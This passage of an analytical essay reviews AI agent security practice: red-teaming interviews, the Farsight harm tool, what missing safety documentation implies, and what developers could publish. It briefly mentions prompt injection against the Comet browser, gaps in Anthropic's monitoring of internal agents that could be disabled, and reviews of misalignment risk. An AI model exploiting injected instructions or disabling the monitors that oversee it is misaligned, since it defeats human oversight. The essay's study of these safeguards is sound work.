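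*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) is more critical of developers. Based on penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), it says that developers often leave security to vague instructions for the model or to users who cannot fully assess the risks. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment supports this criticism, since safety instructions reduced but did not eliminate forbidden tool calls.

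The paper recommends that researchers supply ready-made protections, such as a sandbox that a programmer can add with a simple call, rather than expect every developer to become a security expert. This seems realistic for a small team whose agent reads strangers' emails, though it would not stop a customer from using the agent for fraud.

### Red teamers on time, incentives and expertise

Companies' accounts of red teaming usually end with a fix, but people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) described other outcomes. The 17 interviewees, all in China, tested generative AI or did closely related work. They included company staff, outside contractors and university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

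Many of the tests started too late to change much. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that stage can require expensive rework and delay the launch. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win because it would save trouble later.

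Another contractor's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door, paused the sensors connected to it, and made it produce false disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might be good for social media promotion, then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

Regulation gave companies a reason to test, but the testing was sometimes narrow. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company said that the team discussed only its assigned keywords. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry. The engineer expected regulators to pursue only the worst offender and thought that the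 safest company would lose customers.

Ren and colleagues also found that the testers often had less standing than the people whose work they tested. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team was four part-time interns. Few testers used research on the product's users. When the researchers asked testers whom they were protecting, the answers ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's platform.

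Bringing in specialists did not always solve this. The developers of a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, whose standard questionnaires worked well in a clinic. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the same questions, and the team had to shorten them. A product like this needs people who understand both distressed users and how people behave with chatbots, and one person may not have both kinds of expertise.

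*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports similar gaps from earlier research. Most company red teamers have limited knowledge of languages, culture, law or ethics, and most testing is in English. The paper adds that most AI experts overlook insider threats. This matters for the agents Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied, because when an agent serves a company's own staff, any malicious user would be an employee.

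Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how often managers suppress findings, and several participants were academics with no product to release. The researchers also heard mostly from testers, and a manager who stopped a test may have had reasons that the tester did not know. Chinese companies also face content rules that shape what they test for. But Microsoft's red team also depends on other people to fix what it finds, so this arrangement is not unique to China.

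### Tools that help developers imagine harm

If testing comes too late, developers could try to think of harms earlier. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool for people who are just starting to prototype an AI application. When someone writes a prompt for an English-to-French translator, for example, Farsight displays a warning symbol beside the prompt. Clicking the symbol brings up news articles about relevant incidents, along with possible uses and harms that a language model has generated. The developer can explore and edit these, and consider who might suffer from each harm.

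In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms after using Farsight, even without the tool's suggestions in front of them. This is encouraging, but the test measured what harms people could think of, not whether they went on to release safer products.

Farsight also dates from a time when a prompt described most of what a prototype could do. An agent's prompt may leave out the tools and permissions that determine how much damage a hijacker could cause. Farsight's news articles describe past incidents, so they are better for reminding developers of known dangers than for finding new ones.

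There is little evidence that longer lists of harms lead teams to change their products. None of these studies compared products from teams with longer and shorter lists, and Ren and colleagues' interviews give some reason for doubt. The list of several thousand sensitive terms kept testers busy with a narrow problem, and the weather system's testers had already found a serious flaw when their managers stopped them. More ideas about possible harms would not have given the weather system's team the permission to continue or the person able to repair the system that it needed.

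### What a missing document can show

Staufer and colleagues caution that "None found" does not mean that a company did no work. The more often companies publish the work they do, the more strongly "None found" suggests that a company did none.

Suppose that 60 of 100 developers test their agents for misuse, and that 30% of those 60 publish the results. Of the 82 developers that publish nothing, 42 (about 51%) have tested their agents. Silence is then very weak evidence that a developer hasn't tested, since it lowers the probability that it has from 60% to 51%. But if 90% of those who test publish their results, only 46 developers are silent and just 6 of them (13%) have tested, so silence is strong evidence that a developer hasn't tested.

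A missing document therefore means more for a company that normally publishes long system cards than for an enterprise vendor, which may show its security reports only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Because the researchers invited corrections, a company's silence means slightly more than it otherwise would, although many companies ignore emails from academics.

Perplexity's Comet shows how a blank entry can mislead. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the browser, but they noted that Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, so it had clearly done some work on the problem. Brave's attack is much better evidence about Comet's security than the blank entry, because it showed that the defences Comet had shortly after its release were inadequate.

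Public documents can also give too favourable an impression. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their October review from the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concerned misalignment rather than misuse.

### What developers could safely publish

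Developers argue that detailed disclosure helps attackers, and they are plainly right about some details. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring of its internal agents does not cover all their activity and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses out of the public version, so anyone hoping to evade the monitoring has to find them independently.

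Companies also withhold information to keep it from competitors, which is a different reason from keeping it from criminals. A British parliamentary committee asked about the parts that Anthropic had removed from METR's report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to provide them because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The report was not about misuse, but a company that withholds its misuse tests should also explain whether it is worried about criminals or rivals, because the public has less reason to accept secrecy that only protects a commercial advantage.

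Staufer and colleagues ask developers for a system card for each agent, documentation of sandboxing, and policies on how agents behave on websites. A company can provide all of these without publishing a working attack. A system card can state what the testers tried to make the agent do, which tools the agent had, how many attempts the testers made and how often they succeeded. A detailed plan of the sandbox might help someone escape from it, but a customer mainly needs to know that the sandbox exists and what it isolates.

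A poor result could still tell criminals which product to attack, but this objection is weaker now that success rates for named models in Gray Swan's contests have been published. Embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent to publishing. Willison criticised Anthropic over the attack success rate it published for its browser agent, but he had no such figure to criticise for companies that didn't publish one. Voluntary disclosure can therefore penalise the more open companies, which supports Staufer and colleagues' suggestion that governments may need to require structured reporting.

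Another option is for an outside evaluator to read the confidential material and publish a judgement. The terms of access matter a great deal. METR's November review of Anthropic's automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), states that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, but a veto is worse than a redaction because the public may never hear of a blocked review.

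Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on evaluators' private judgement, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from evidence they cannot see. Cotra is writing about the loss of human control over AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Prompt injection is easier to measure, so developers could publish most of their evidence about it. But if a company explained exactly which patterns make it suspend an account for fraud, fraudsters would avoid them. For fraud detection, a confidential audit with a public verdict may be the best that outsiders can get.
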